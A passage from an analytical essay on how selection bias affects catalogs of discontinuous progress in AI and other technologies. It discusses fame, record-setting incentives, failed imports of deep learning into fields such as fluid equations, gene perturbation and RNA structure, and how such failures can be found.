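| Go | Scattered results from about 1980 | 2015 to 2017 | About 10 years (Christiano's guess) | Yes, on Grace's 2013 list |
| Protein structure (CASP) | 1994 | 2018 and 2020 | From about 1 year to very large, depending on the trend | By biologists, yes; by AI researchers, probably not |

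The first and last columns can disagree, as they do for CASP. Early tracking makes the measurement trustworthy, because nobody chose the measure to highlight the jump, but it doesn't mean the series was picked from the pool without bias.

### The case that fame inflates the count

After a jump makes news, somebody graphs the performance that led up to it, which makes the series easy to find and propose. Series without jumps don't get this attention, so they are less likely to come up when a researcher asks for examples.

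This happened in a second conversation from late 2021, between Christiano and Yudkowsky. A new program, EfficientZero, had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play, and had far outscored earlier programs given the same amount. Yudkowsky cited it as evidence that, if the claims held, would falsify Christiano's view that AI progress is gradual. He probably would not have mentioned the benchmark if the latest program had improved on the last by 5 percent.

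Christiano replied with a rough guess that programs tested on this task had become about four times as efficient in one year and twice as efficient in the next, before EfficientZero added a factor of four. That is an eightfold gain over the two earlier years, or about 2.8 times a year. At that rate, a fourfold gain is worth 1.3 years of progress. EfficientZero's took one year, so by AI Impacts' method it was about four months ahead of trend. Even a tenfold gain, the largest Yudkowsky suggested, would have put it a little over a year ahead. A catalog of recent AI that counted jumps of a few months would probably contain many cases like this one, most of which would have entered it the same way.

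AI companies add to the problem because they choose which results to advertise. In 2025, eleven prominent developers highlighted 231 different benchmarks across 139 model releases. With that many to choose from, a company can usually find some on which its new model jumped ahead, and outsiders will hear about those.

Fame explains surprisingly little about the AI part of the AI Impacts catalog, though the argument is strong in principle. Chess and ImageNet add nothing to the group's 32 percent figure, and the catalog omits Go and protein structure, where the jumps were larger and made headlines around the world. If fame inflated the figure, it did so through non-AI entries such as ships, bridges and explosives.

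### The case that fame hides jumps

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes nearly the opposite argument in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*. Progress on ImageNet looks smooth, especially in the later years, although only a handful of ideas account for most of it. Part of the smoothness comes from steadily growing computing power. Greenblatt thinks another part comes from researchers who want to hold the record and stop tuning a new system once it does.

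His example is batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals passing between the layers of a network while it trains. He considers it a relatively large advance, because removing it from current models would greatly harm them even after retuning. Yet the paper that introduced it lowered ImageNet's top-5 error only from 4.94 to 4.82 percent. If the error had kept shrinking by the same percentage each year as it had since AlexNet, a drop that size would have taken two or three weeks.

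The paper also reported reaching an earlier model's accuracy with fourteen times fewer training steps, which looks like a jump. The jump hardly appears on a graph of record accuracy over time, because later groups combined the technique with their own ideas and achieved the rest of the gain in a series of small records.

Greenblatt allows for an exception. When authors can easily beat the record by a wide margin, they will presumably do so, and he thinks that happened with ResNet, a 2015 design that made much deeper networks trainable. So the incentive shrinks middling gains but not the biggest ones. That makes it less of a problem for a catalog with a ten-year threshold than for a catalog of recent AI with a threshold of a few months, because a few months is about how long a field needs to absorb a new technique.

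The evidence is thin. Greenblatt describes his post as quick and not thorough, and batch normalization is a single case. Someone could test whether researchers stop early by taking a large set of record curves and counting how many new records beat the old one only slightly. If researchers do stop early, there should be far more tiny gains than one would expect from the spread of the other gains. Ordinary tinkering also produces tiny gains, though, so the test would have to separate papers that introduce a new method from papers that only change a setting.

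A commenter on the post also notes that a benchmark leaves little room for improvement once programs get more than 90 percent right, especially if some of its labels are wrong. Microsoft's Florence model, for example, could raise top-5 accuracy on ImageNet only to just over 99 percent. The commenter was more impressed that it scored 97 percent without having trained on ImageNet's examples, a result that a catalog following only the famous score would have missed.

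The other commenter agrees that incentives add points to the curve, but doubts that this makes a jump just before artificial general intelligence any less likely. That seems right, if incomplete. Smooth progress on benchmarks while everyone is chasing records is weak evidence about a period when people have other goals, and Greenblatt draws a similar lesson.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on handpicking

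Yudkowsky also suspects bias in the choice of series. In the discussion with Cotra, he wondered whether the world usually behaves smoothly or whether people who like smooth graphs can find industries that have them. The only very smooth measure he would accept as an obvious choice was the size of the world economy, and he thought it was a special case because it adds up so many small things that no single invention can move it much.

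Smooth series are also selected on the outcome when people list them because they are smooth. The price of solar panels and the cost of sequencing a genome, for example, appear in many presentations because they make such good curves. In addition to the third question in the fame test, whether anyone would have listed a jumpy series without its jump, a researcher should ask whether anyone would have listed a smooth series if it had been ragged.

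Christiano replied that nobody had handpicked the smooth examples. He wrote that "we've been looking at all the examples we can find" and that almost nothing in them resembled the leap that Yudkowsky expects from AI. He asked for an example other than nuclear weapons, and Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Christiano answered that the aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered, and that by then aviation had become more like an industry.

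The AI Impacts catalog partly supports him, since several of its ten large, robust jumps had little effect on the world. The Great Eastern, five times the weight of any earlier ship, lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month. The Paris Gun of 1918 shot higher than anything before it, but its shells were small and it could only hit targets the size of a city. Nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles plainly did change the world, but the catalog contains fewer than ten technologies that jumped and also mattered straight away.

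The weak spot in Christiano's reply is the phrase "all the examples we can find". People can find a series only if somebody kept records, and large industries keep much better records than small workshops. If large industries also progress more smoothly, as Christiano believes, then even a search of everything on record, with no handpicking, will turn up too many smooth curves.

Yudkowsky worried that somebody had adjusted the measure after AlphaGo until the result seemed predictable. Christiano replied that the graph of Go progress he was using came from 2014. Because the graph predates AlphaGo, nobody could have drawn it to explain the jump away. The trend could still be wrong, though, and Yudkowsky doubted that the programs of 2012 had been as strong as their ranks implied.

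Christiano's second reply was that big jumps come where few people work. He would be surprised by a giant jump in a field where many people were already making slow, steady progress, and he expected that many people would usually be working on a field worth a lot of money. He explained the jump in Go by saying that hardly anyone had invested in it before DeepMind did. He ranked some fields from least to most crowded, starting with learning Atari games from little data, followed by language modelling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modelling in 2021 and computer vision in 2021. He expected work close to transformative AI to be far more crowded than any of these.

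Yudkowsky objected that a head count can mislead. He guessed that the world might have 300 machine translation programmers, most of them applying known techniques to a new language or making a small change that beats the record by 1.2 percent for a publication. Greenblatt describes benchmark research similarly, but thinks the small steps conceal ideas that people have already had. Yudkowsky thinks people busy with small steps may overlook a large idea for years, and that the research leading to the most dangerous AI could also be in a neglected area. Christiano agreed that his own view depends on that research not being neglected.

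If Christiano is right about crowds, the same series can jump while it is obscure and turn smooth once it is famous. ImageNet fits this pattern, since AlexNet won the contest's third edition and the smooth curve Greenblatt describes comes from the years after that win drew people in. The fame test therefore depends on whether the series became famous before or after it jumped, because a series being famous today is compatible with either bias.

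### Evidence from popular benchmarks

Data on who sets records is relevant to the argument about crowds. Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, studied about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks from Papers With Code. They grouped the papers behind those results into communities of researchers and institutions. The communities most likely to improve the record combined several institutions, included both universities and companies, and kept working on the benchmark over time.

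That fits Christiano's description of fields where many people push steadily. The pressure Greenblatt describes also seems real. The European Commission co-published the study, and its summary, *AI research* (2021), says that careers and project funding may come to depend on good results as a benchmark gains influence. It warns that judging a breakthrough only by whether it beats the record could encourage incremental research.

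Neither finding shows whether progress is smoother on famous benchmarks than on obscure ones. A record can improve by a small step or by a jump, and the study included no obscure benchmarks. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues say their results cannot be extrapolated beyond the popular benchmarks they selected.

The larger collection that Ott and colleagues studied comes closer to a comparison. They used ImageNet to illustrate steady growth and PROTEINS, a far less famous benchmark for classifying protein molecules (unrelated to CASP), to illustrate a long stagnation followed by a burst. Two examples don't establish a pattern, but the researchers published which cluster each benchmark fell into, so anyone could check whether the bursts are concentrated among benchmarks that few papers use. That check would miss benchmarks with fewer than five records.

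Their data also hint at how benchmarks become popular. They compared twenty heavily used data sets with twenty little-used ones, all with first results in 2018. Of the popular ones, 35 percent had their own public leaderboard, and none of the others did. Half of the popular ones had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the others. If AI benchmarks become popular mostly because of who made them and how easy they are to use, then dramatic jumps contribute less to their fame than the inflation argument requires. The comparison didn't look at jumps, so it can't rule out that they matter too.

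### What forecasters expected

Yudkowsky has claimed that the people who find Christiano's gradual view of AI progress convincing are the same people who were surprised by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. Metaculus, a forecasting website, offers a rough check on this claim, because its forecasts have tended to agree with Christiano's view and some of its questions related to all three systems.

Before DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over the professional Fan Hui, the median forecast that a program would beat a top human player in 2016 was around 30 percent. It rose to 90 percent after the announcement. Forecasters gave AlphaGo a 64 percent chance against the champion Lee Sedol. The 30 percent forecast is weaker evidence of foresight because the head of DeepMind had already hinted at a breakthrough when the question opened.

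GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, doesn't look like a discontinuity in perplexity on the benchmark data. Perplexity is a common measure of language models, and it is lower the better a model predicts the next word. On a perplexity question for 2019, Metaculus forecasters had expected more progress than there was, mostly because of the question's wording.

From early 2019, forecasters put the chance of a breakthrough in protein folding by 2031 above 80 percent. AlphaFold 2 came in 2020, probably much earlier than they expected, although it did not technically meet the forecasting question's strict criteria. The first AlphaFold had already won a protein-folding contest by early 2019, so the forecasters had seen one leap before they made their estimate.

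Three events and a few questions, two of which opened after forecasters already had a strong hint, are too little evidence to tell whether believers in gradual progress forecast badly. They are more useful for distinguishing surprise from discontinuity. GPT-3 became famous even though it was not a jump on the obvious measure. A commenter on *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* explains that it shocked people who had dismissed simply building larger models, because the trend continued when they had expected it to stop.

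People remember events that surprised them, and progress that stays on trend can surprise people who expected less. A catalog drawn from famous events will therefore include some on-trend progress as well as jumps, which reduces the inflation from selection bias. Surprise at on-trend progress probably also helps explain why so many of the suggestions AI Impacts received turned out not to be discontinuities.

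### Which way the bias runs

If people came to know a series through its jump, choosing series by fame inflates the count of jumps. This applies to ImageNet up to 2012 and to the Atari task. It also applies to protein structure if the catalog's compilers are AI researchers, even though the protein scores are sound. The compilers can correct for this in protein structure by going back to the pool and adding the contests that biologists were running in the same years, whether or not those contests made the news.

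If a benchmark was already popular before the period under study, its fame lowers the count of jumps. ImageNet after AlexNet is the clearest case. The effect is small at a threshold of ten years and could be large at a threshold of months. Series that are famous for being smooth, such as the prices of industrial products, also lower the count, but because they were more likely to be included in the catalog.

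Chess and Go were both on a list before their jumps, so fame had little influence on whether they were included. Fame may have smoothed the chess ratings a little, because so many people were working on the programs. For Go, the sparse record is a larger concern, since it could make the jump look bigger or smaller than it was.

Deleting every series that fails the third question would introduce a new bias. The remaining series would mostly come from old, crowded fields with good records, where Christiano expects few jumps. Someone replying to Greenblatt similarly argues that the first few key innovations in a new technology tend to be more discontinuous than later ones, as with early aeroplanes compared with modern airliners. A catalog without young fields would leave out those early jumps.

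It is better to keep every series, record the three answers beside it, and give the percentage of series with jumps both for the whole catalog and for the series that somebody had listed beforehand. With a threshold of ten years, protein structure probably counts as a jump and Go is borderline, so one or two of the four AI series here have jumps. Of the two listed beforehand, chess and Go, at most one does. These samples are too small to give a useful estimate of a rate, but with forty series the gap between the two percentages would be worth knowing.

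## Finding the fields where an imported method failed

Questions about fame can only test series that somebody has charted, so they miss the fields where a promising new method arrived but did not improve the record. Many of the best-known jumps in AI involve an imported method, meaning a general technique brought into a field that had relied on its own specialised ones. The import is usually deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on examples. It came to image recognition with AlexNet, to Go with AlphaGo and to protein structure with AlphaFold. Researchers have also tried it on sales forecasts, fluid flow, the effects of switching genes on and off, and the shapes of RNA molecules. Few catalogs of jumps would mention those attempts, whatever their results.

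A failed import is an imported method that did not beat the field's existing methods in a fair test. A catalog that omits failed imports can still describe every jump correctly, but readers can't use it to judge how likely the next import is to cause a jump.

### Why failures leave no trace

A method that scores below the record adds no point to a record curve. In 2022 the protein contest CASP added RNA, and 42 groups submitted predictions. *Assessment of three-dimensional RNA structure prediction in CASP15* reports that many of them had never published on RNA and were trying deep learning approaches new to the field. The four groups that ranked highest did not use deep learning. A record curve would show only the winner's score for that year, so a researcher using it later could not tell whether deep learning had been tried and lost or had never been tried.

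Authors also seldom publish results where their method lost, or they put them where few people will see them. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, measured this for research that uses machine learning to solve partial differential equations, which describe how things like fluids change over space and time. In a random sample of articles, 232 abstracts mentioned a good or bad experimental result. Of these, 220 mentioned only good results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only bad ones.

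They also found a natural experiment in two sets of articles. The first set, of 76 articles, presented solvers that, according to their authors, ran faster or with less computation than a standard numerical method. The second, of 60 articles drawn at random, used physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique known to be far slower than standard methods on ordinary problems of this kind. Although both sets compared their accuracy with standard methods, 61 abstracts (80 percent) in the first set reported speed, compared with 5 (8 percent) in the second. Only 7 articles in the second set reported speed anywhere.

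A reader who skims abstracts is therefore nearly ten times as likely to learn a solver's speed when the solver is fast as when it is slow. This is close to a direct measurement of an inclusion ratio. It is imperfect because people who use physics-informed networks may care more about other problems, such as inferring unknown quantities from data, where the technique has had some success. McGreivy and Hakim call their findings evidence of reporting bias but don't call them proof.

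### Two percentages that people confuse

Suppose a researcher could see every attempt to import a method, including the failures. In this invented example, she examines 100 fields and finds attempts in 60 of them.

| Invented example | Jumped | Did not jump | Total | Share that jumped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried the import | 9 | 51 | 60 | 15% |
| Did not try it | 1 | 39 | 40 | 2.5% |
| All fields | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10% |

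In this example, nine of the ten jumps, or 90 percent, came from the import, but only 15 percent of the imports produced a jump. Somebody who has read the history of the ten jumps may wrongly expect a jump to follow in most fields that a general method enters. The import still matters a great deal, since fields that tried it were six times as likely to jump as fields that did not.

The 90 percent depends heavily on how many fields tried the import. If only 10 of the 100 had tried it and the chances of a jump stayed the same, one would expect 1.5 jumps with the import and 2.25 without. The import's share of the jumps would fall to 40 percent, though the method would be just as powerful. A forecaster who wants to know what will happen when a general method reaches a new field therefore needs the 15 percent, and the 2.5 percent to compare it with. Both require knowing about fields where nothing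 happened.

Overlooking failures quickly raises the calculated rate above 15 percent. If the researcher found all nine jumps but only 17 of the 51 other imports, she would calculate 9 out of 26, or 35 percent. If she found none of the others, she would get 100 percent, which is roughly what a person gets by listing famous examples from memory.

Of the 51 imports that did not produce a jump, some lost to the old methods and are failed imports, while others won by an ordinary margin. The ordinary wins are evidence against the claim that imports cause jumps, but they don't show that the imported methods failed. A catalog should record the two groups separately, because a forecaster who expects steady progress would predict plenty of ordinary wins.

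### Wins against a weak comparison method

The literature sometimes presents a failed import as a success. McGreivy and Hakim reviewed the articles they could find, up to April 2023, that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with that of a standard numerical method. They found 82, none from before 2016. Of these, 76 reported that machine learning did better, 4 that it did worse, and 2 that the results were similar or varied.

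They judged each of the 76 wins by two rules. The first required comparing the two solvers at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver can run faster on a coarser grid, at some loss of accuracy, so it is unfair to time a very accurate standard solver against a rough machine learning one. Without this rule, they point out, one could find that a standard method is orders of magnitude faster than itself. The second rule required the standard solver to be an efficient one for the equation, because some are orders of magnitude slower than others.

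Sixty of the 76 articles (79 percent) broke at least one rule, and so had used a weak comparison method. Fourteen passed, and two were doubtful. The articles that passed tended to report smaller gains, which suggests that the most striking results are the most likely to depend on a weak comparison. This is a problem for a catalog of jumps because it collects striking results.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger standard solvers, and machine learning lost in seven. One machine learning solver that had looked a thousand times faster turned out to be ten times slower. The most cited article in the review had reported a gain of up to a thousand times, but the repeat found a gain of only seven times. The ten comparisons came mostly from well-known articles on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so the seven-in-ten rate may not hold for the remaining wins.

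Machine learning probably won in roughly 21 to 84 percent of the 82 articles, compared with 93 percent as published. The lower figure counts only the 14 fair wins and the three wins that survived retesting, or 17 articles. The upper figure, 69 articles, assumes that every untested or doubtful win was also real. These percentages are shares of articles rather than fields, and they count wins by any margin, including those too small to be jumps.

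The review is now dated. It covers roughly the first seven years of a fast-moving area, leaves out weather and climate, and cannot show how solvers from 2026 would perform. A cataloger could fairly record this field as "mixed, as of April 2023" and look for a newer comparison.

In biology, too, weak comparison methods have made the imported method look better than it is. In a perturbation experiment, researchers turn a gene's activity up or down in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. There are far too many combinations of genes to test them all, so a program that could predict the results would be valuable. Several groups have built foundation models for cells, which are large networks that learn general patterns from millions of cells and are then adapted to particular tasks.

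Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five of these models and two other deep learning programs with rules too simple to be serious biological models. One data set contained 100 single-gene experiments and 124 experiments on pairs of genes. They adapted the models using all the single genes and half the pairs, then tested the models' predictions for the other 62 pairs, repeating the process with five random splits.

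The simple rule for pairs adds up the separate effects:

predicted activity = activity with gene A changed + activity with gene B changed − activity in untreated cells

If changing A raises some other gene by two units on the scale used and changing B raises it by one, the rule predicts a rise of three. It uses no data from the pairs. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this rule. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify pairs with a surprising combined effect, which by definition addition cannot predict. None did better than a rule that always predicts no change. For most genes, three of the foundation models made the same prediction in every experiment.

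On single genes the models had not seen, no deep model consistently beat a small linear model, or even the average of the training experiments. Earlier papers introducing some of these models had reported wins, and Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found reasons for those wins in how the comparisons were made. One paper compared its model with a program that was not designed to predict unseen perturbations. In another, the linear model seems to have been set up so that it predicted no change for any gene it had not seen.

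Other teams reached similar results with different data. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), from Pfizer, describes a simple method that beat the best deep learning programs. In *Systema*, which covers ten data sets, plain averages performed about as well as three established models. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports that a method with no neural network matched or beat four deep learning programs on four data sets, although the task was to transfer one known treatment's effect to a new group of cells.

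According to the review article *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, however, some recent comparisons have found measures on which the foundation models do better, and "the jury is still out". A catalog entry would have to name the measure as well as the date. A win deserves less weight if somebody went looking for a favourable measure after the models had lost on the obvious ones, but the obvious measures may also have been poor. The review recommends choosing the measure by what people will use the predictions for.

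### RNA, where the losers were scored

The RNA rounds of CASP are better evidence than any search of the literature, because the assessors score every group that enters, whether or not it wins. The contest also gives an unusually clean comparison between areas. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that deep learning dominated most areas of the 2024 round, but it did not dominate the RNA part.

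In that round, 65 groups predicted 42 targets made of RNA or DNA, alone or bound to other molecules. Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16*, found that the best groups were all human experts and that many groups beat the server running AlphaFold 3, a version of AlphaFold that also handles RNA. They scored predictions from 0 to 1, and at least one group scored above 0.45, which indicates roughly the right overall fold, on 21 of 36 single-molecule targets. For 19 of those 21, a known similar structure could serve as a template. After accounting for the available templates, Kretsch and colleagues saw no notable gain in accuracy over earlier contests.

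RNA structure prediction most likely lags because of a shortage of data. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* notes that the public archive of molecular structures covers RNA poorly, and describes RNA prediction as stuck in a "pre-AlphaFold era". The same general method can produce a famous jump in one field and no jump in a neighbouring field that has too few examples to learn from.

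RNA is harder to classify as a failure than it looks. Vfold, the group that won in 2024, combined templates with AlphaFold 3, according to *DRfold2 is a deep learning-based tool*. On twenty of the RNA targets, Vfold averaged 0.566 and the AlphaFold 3 server averaged 0.501. A cataloger could code this as a failure, since the automatic method lost when used alone, or as a modest success, since the winning human team relied on it. Either choice is defensible if the same rule is applied to every field.

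A second contest came out much the same way. *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that drew more than 1,700 teams on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. Entrants submitted programs that ran without human help, and the organisers tested them on 20 structures that became public only after entries had closed. The best strategy searched for templates and did not use deep learning. The winning program switched to a deep learning method for some targets, and its average score rose from 0.577 to 0.593 when the researchers made it use templates for every target.

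Vfold's experts had also made predictions for ten of the targets, and they averaged 0.507. The top three programs averaged 0.491, 0.425 and 0.418 on those ten, but with so few targets the gaps were not statistically significant. All three programs clearly beat AlphaFold 3 over the full set, and the one in third place overall was a retrained imitation of AlphaFold that used no templates. After the contest, Lee and colleagues built a deep network that also takes templates as input, and it reached 0.640 on the same targets. They say it still needs a blind test.

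CASP (2026) describes deep learning methods for RNA and DNA structure as "usually no better than classical approaches", and says that both kinds fail badly when no similar structure is known. It also says that new deep learning methods are appearing quickly, and it included the problem in its 2026 round to test them. The assessors were due to post their results on 29 November 2026, the day before the conference opened. Anyone coding the RNA case now should use that assessment and treat the 2024 result as the earlier entry.

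### Verdicts that reversed

For years, the standard example of a failed import was deep learning on ordinary tables, such as those with a row for each patient and a column for each fact about them. In the early 2020s, the usual advice for predicting one column from the others was to use boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before. Deep networks took longer to train and often did worse.

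That advice is out of date. *TabArena* (2025) uses about 25 million runs to compare 16 kinds of model on 51 data sets, chosen from 1,053 candidates to represent real-world tables of small to medium size. Newer deep networks matched or beat boosted trees, and so did foundation models on small tables. Foundation models are trained on many tables in advance and can make predictions about a new one with little or no further training. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a paper from the developers of one of these models, reported in May that the model had again raised the best performance on TabArena, against competitors that included the main boosted-tree programs and a system that combines many models.

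A researcher who coded tables as a failed import in 2022 would have been right at the time but wrong three years later. The reversal also does not look like a jump, because "as well as boosted trees or better" describes a method that matched boosted trees and then slightly surpassed them. Measuring the change in years would require dated scores on a fixed set of tables, which a comparison made at a single date cannot provide.

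Forecasting has followed the same pattern, but less completely. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) traces the argument between statistical and machine learning methods back to a 2018 study by Spyros Makridakis and colleagues. In that study, simple statistical formulas beat the machine learning methods of the day on data from M3, a well-known forecasting contest. The newer import is again the foundation model, which learns from thousands of time series and forecasts series that were not in its training data.

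By late 2025 the results were mixed. Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, found that the models' performance depended on the kinds of data they were trained on. On unfamiliar real-world series, even models adapted to the task were not consistently much better than small dedicated ones, despite being much larger. But in August 2026, *LiveHouse-TS* found that foundation models consistently beat statistical methods on ten live data sets without any adaptation. Toto-1.0 was consistently worse than the other foundation models, and no model was best at everything.

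The two results are compatible, since beating a statistical formula is easier than beating a small model tuned for the task. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) summarises earlier benchmarks as showing that foundation models were competitive but did not beat finely tuned specialist models, and did worse than statistical methods on irregular series. Someone coding the field has to decide which of these rivals counts as the existing method. If the question is whether the record improved, the right choice is the best one available.

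Reversals can also be false, because a foundation model learns from very large collections of series, which may include the test series or close relatives of them. A model that has already seen the test data will look like a successful import. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) is about this leakage. The obvious remedy is to test on newly collected or live data, as more recent comparisons have begun to do. *Foundation or Formula?* instead tests Google's TimesFM-3 on simulated series, where the researcher knows the process that generated each one and can see why a method wins.

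### When to write "not yet"

These five fields would need five different codes:

| Field | Earlier result for the import | Latest result | Suggested code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid equations | Beat standard methods in 76 of 82 articles | Lost 7 of 10 retests against stronger methods | Mixed, April 2023 |
| Gene perturbation | Wins in the papers that introduced the models | Lost to simple rules in 2025; some measures now favour it | Failed on prediction error, 2025; disputed since |
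| RNA structure | Lost to expert groups in 2022 | Level with older methods in 2024 and 2025; often combined with them | Not yet, 2025; check the 2026 round |
| Tables | Usually behind boosted trees | Level or ahead from 2025 | Reversed, no sign of a jump |
| Forecasting | Behind statistical formulas in 2018 | Ahead of them on live data in 2026, not clearly ahead of tuned specialists | Partly reversed |

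At least two of the five have moved towards the imported method, and none has moved permanently away from it. This is a fair reason to write "not yet" instead of "failed", as Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did in their title. As methods improve and data accumulate, an imported method that loses today can win later, even if the earlier result was correct.

The claim that a failed import will eventually succeed can never be proven false. If every failure counts as a delay, the share of imports that eventually succeed is 100 percent by definition, which is useless to a forecaster. A time limit fixes this. Doctors who follow patients after an operation measure how many fall ill within five years, and they count separately the patients they have followed for less time. A catalog can likewise report the share of imports that produced a jump within five years of the first serious attempt.

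In the invented example, suppose that 30 of the 60 imports began more than five years ago and that 6 of those jumped within five years. The other 30 are more recent, and 3 have jumped so far. The overall share is 15 percent, but the share among the older imports is 20 percent. The recent imports lower the overall share only because they have had less time to jump. Counting only the older imports raises the estimated success rate, but a catalog builder who suspects that jumps are overcounted should still make this correction.

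Successive imports into the same field are also hard to count. The networks that lost to boosted trees in 2022 and the foundation models that compete with them in 2026 are both neural networks but have little else in common. If they count as one import, tables are a single field where the method took a few years to work. If they count as two, the field has one failure and one ordinary win. Suppose each of the 60 invented fields had tried three generations of method and the same nine jumps occurred. The jump rate would be 15 percent by field but 5 percent by attempt (9 of 180). The rate by field suits someone asking whether a field will ever jump because of a broad technique, and the rate by attempt suits someone asking about a particular new model.

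Adding these five fields to image recognition, Go and protein structure would not give a meaningful success rate for imported methods, even though three of the eight imports were great successes. Those three were chosen because they are famous, and several of the other five comparisons are known because a negative result was surprising. The paper by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues presumably attracted more readers than one that confirmed what everybody expected. Both groups are therefore at least partly selected on the outcome.

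### Whether failure means too little effort

Someone who expects imports to cause jumps can reasonably reply that most failed imports were never tried properly. A professor and a student might spend one summer adapting a standard network, and when it loses to a method that specialists have refined for thirty years, the attempt is recorded as a failure. AlphaFold, by contrast, came from a well-funded laboratory that worked on one problem for years. On this view, the 15 percent in the invented example reflects how little effort most people put in more than what a general method can do.

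There is some evidence that imported methods may have failed partly because the attempts were limited. Many of the groups that entered the first RNA round of CASP were new to RNA. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues spent at most three days adapting each model, mostly used default settings, and had four data sets, all from cancer cells. A company that needed the predictions could do more.

To be fair to the models, the researchers asked their developers to check the code. One model's developers sent a correction, but it made that model's results worse, so the researchers kept the original version. The only method that consistently beat all the others on unseen genes was a linear model that had first learned from perturbation experiments in a different type of cell. Learning from general collections of cells helped only a little. This was the most encouraging finding for the imported method, because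 it suggests that the models may need different data more than longer training.

The Kaggle contest is the best test of the effort argument so far, because so much effort went into it. More than 10,000 people entered over about three months, the organisers gave them prepared data, and they could read one another's ideas. The top two programs still relied on templates, which Lee and colleagues had not expected because recent deep learning programs for RNA had largely dropped them. The result also shows that too little effort can weaken the existing methods. People had switched to the imported method and stopped using a good older technique, so a catalog that compared the new method only with what specialists were then running would have made the test too easy.

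The effort behind an import can also change the forecast. If 20 of the 60 invented imports had a large, well-funded team, and 8 of the 9 jumps came from those 20, then 40 percent of the serious attempts produced a jump, compared with 2.5 percent of the casual ones. The 2.5 percent rate is no better than the rate in fields that never tried the import. Someone forecasting what will happen when a leading AI company turns its attention to a field would want to use the 40 percent rate.

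Funders do not choose imported methods at random. They put money into those whose first results look promising, so the 20 serious attempts may have been the most likely to succeed before anybody spent much. Applying the 40 percent figure to a field where the early signs are poor would be a mistake. A researcher can reduce the problem by measuring the effort put into both the imported and the existing method in the first year or two, before results came in, using something countable such as the number of groups or the amount of computing power. This measure will be rough at best, and for most fields nobody will have recorded the numbers.

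### A search that can find failures

The search should begin with a list of fields compiled for another purpose, such as a journal's subject headings or a contest's categories. For each field, the researcher then asks whether anyone has tried the general method, when they first tried it seriously, and how it compared with the best existing method. Searching for the phrase "deep learning does not outperform" would select for failures, just as searching for dramatic graphs selects for jumps.

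Contests with a fixed list of entrants are the best place to look for failures of an imported method. Entrants commit before they know the result, and the organisers score all of them. CASP requires participants to describe their methods in a published abstract, so a researcher can tell which entries used the imported method. A contest that runs for decades also becomes an archive. In *RNA Puzzles*, a set of slides about a long-running RNA contest, Miao (2026) describes its rounds as building a long-term memory of what the field can and cannot do. Miao also warns that leakage is now a real risk, and recommends separating targets that resemble known structures from new ones.

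Contest results can also be incomplete, because teams that expect to lose may stay away and rankings may leave out groups that attempted few targets. The CASP ranking for RNA, for example, omits groups that attempted fewer than 60 percent. The organisers' plans can help fill these gaps. CASP's announcement for 2026 lists areas where deep learning "has yet to deliver", including antibodies bound to the molecules they attack and drug-like molecules bound to proteins. Such a list is more useful to a catalog builder than paper abstracts because the organisers have no particular method to promote.

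Where there is no contest, the next best source is a systematic comparison by people who built neither method. Review articles are quicker to find and usually name several comparisons, as the review of single-cell methods does for gene perturbation. They can be years out of date, so the researcher should check the newest paper that cites each review. She should also read the tables in papers that introduce later methods, because an imported method that nobody would write a paper about may still appear there among the methods compared.

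McGreivy and Hakim's search is a good model for a field that has neither a contest nor a review. They listed every author they knew in the area, 258 people in the end, and read the titles of everything those people had published since 2016. They then went through every article that cited either of two central papers. This gave 358 candidates, of which 82 met their conditions. A later keyword search found nothing new. They think any articles they missed probably have few citations. If papers in which the imported method failed are cited less, failures would be overrepresented among the missed articles.

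Workshops for negative results can help identify fields where an imported method failed. "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a series that runs alongside large machine learning conferences, accepts papers about reasonable ideas that did not work. These papers sometimes explain why an imported method failed, which authors rarely discuss elsewhere. Because the series includes only failures, it cannot be used to estimate how often imported methods fail. McGreivy and Hakim would like journals to go further and accept studies based on their design, before anyone runs the experiments, so that the results cannot affect publication.

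A group that tries a network for a month and goes back to its old method leaves no record, so the researcher can only ask specialists whether they remember such attempts. She should use a separate code for fields where she cannot tell whether anyone tried. Suppose that in the invented example she confirmed 40 imports, including the nine that jumped, and could not tell in another 20 fields. Jumps attract attention, so it is reasonable to assume that none occurred in those 20. The share of imports that jumped is then between 9 out of 60 and 9 out of 40, or 15 to 23 percent, and she should publish both ends of the range.

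## Choosing the human baseline

A weak human baseline, meaning a low human score for a machine to beat, makes the machine look better than it is, just as a weak comparison method makes an imported method look better than it is. It can also put the date when machines overtook people several years too early.

### Which entries need a human score

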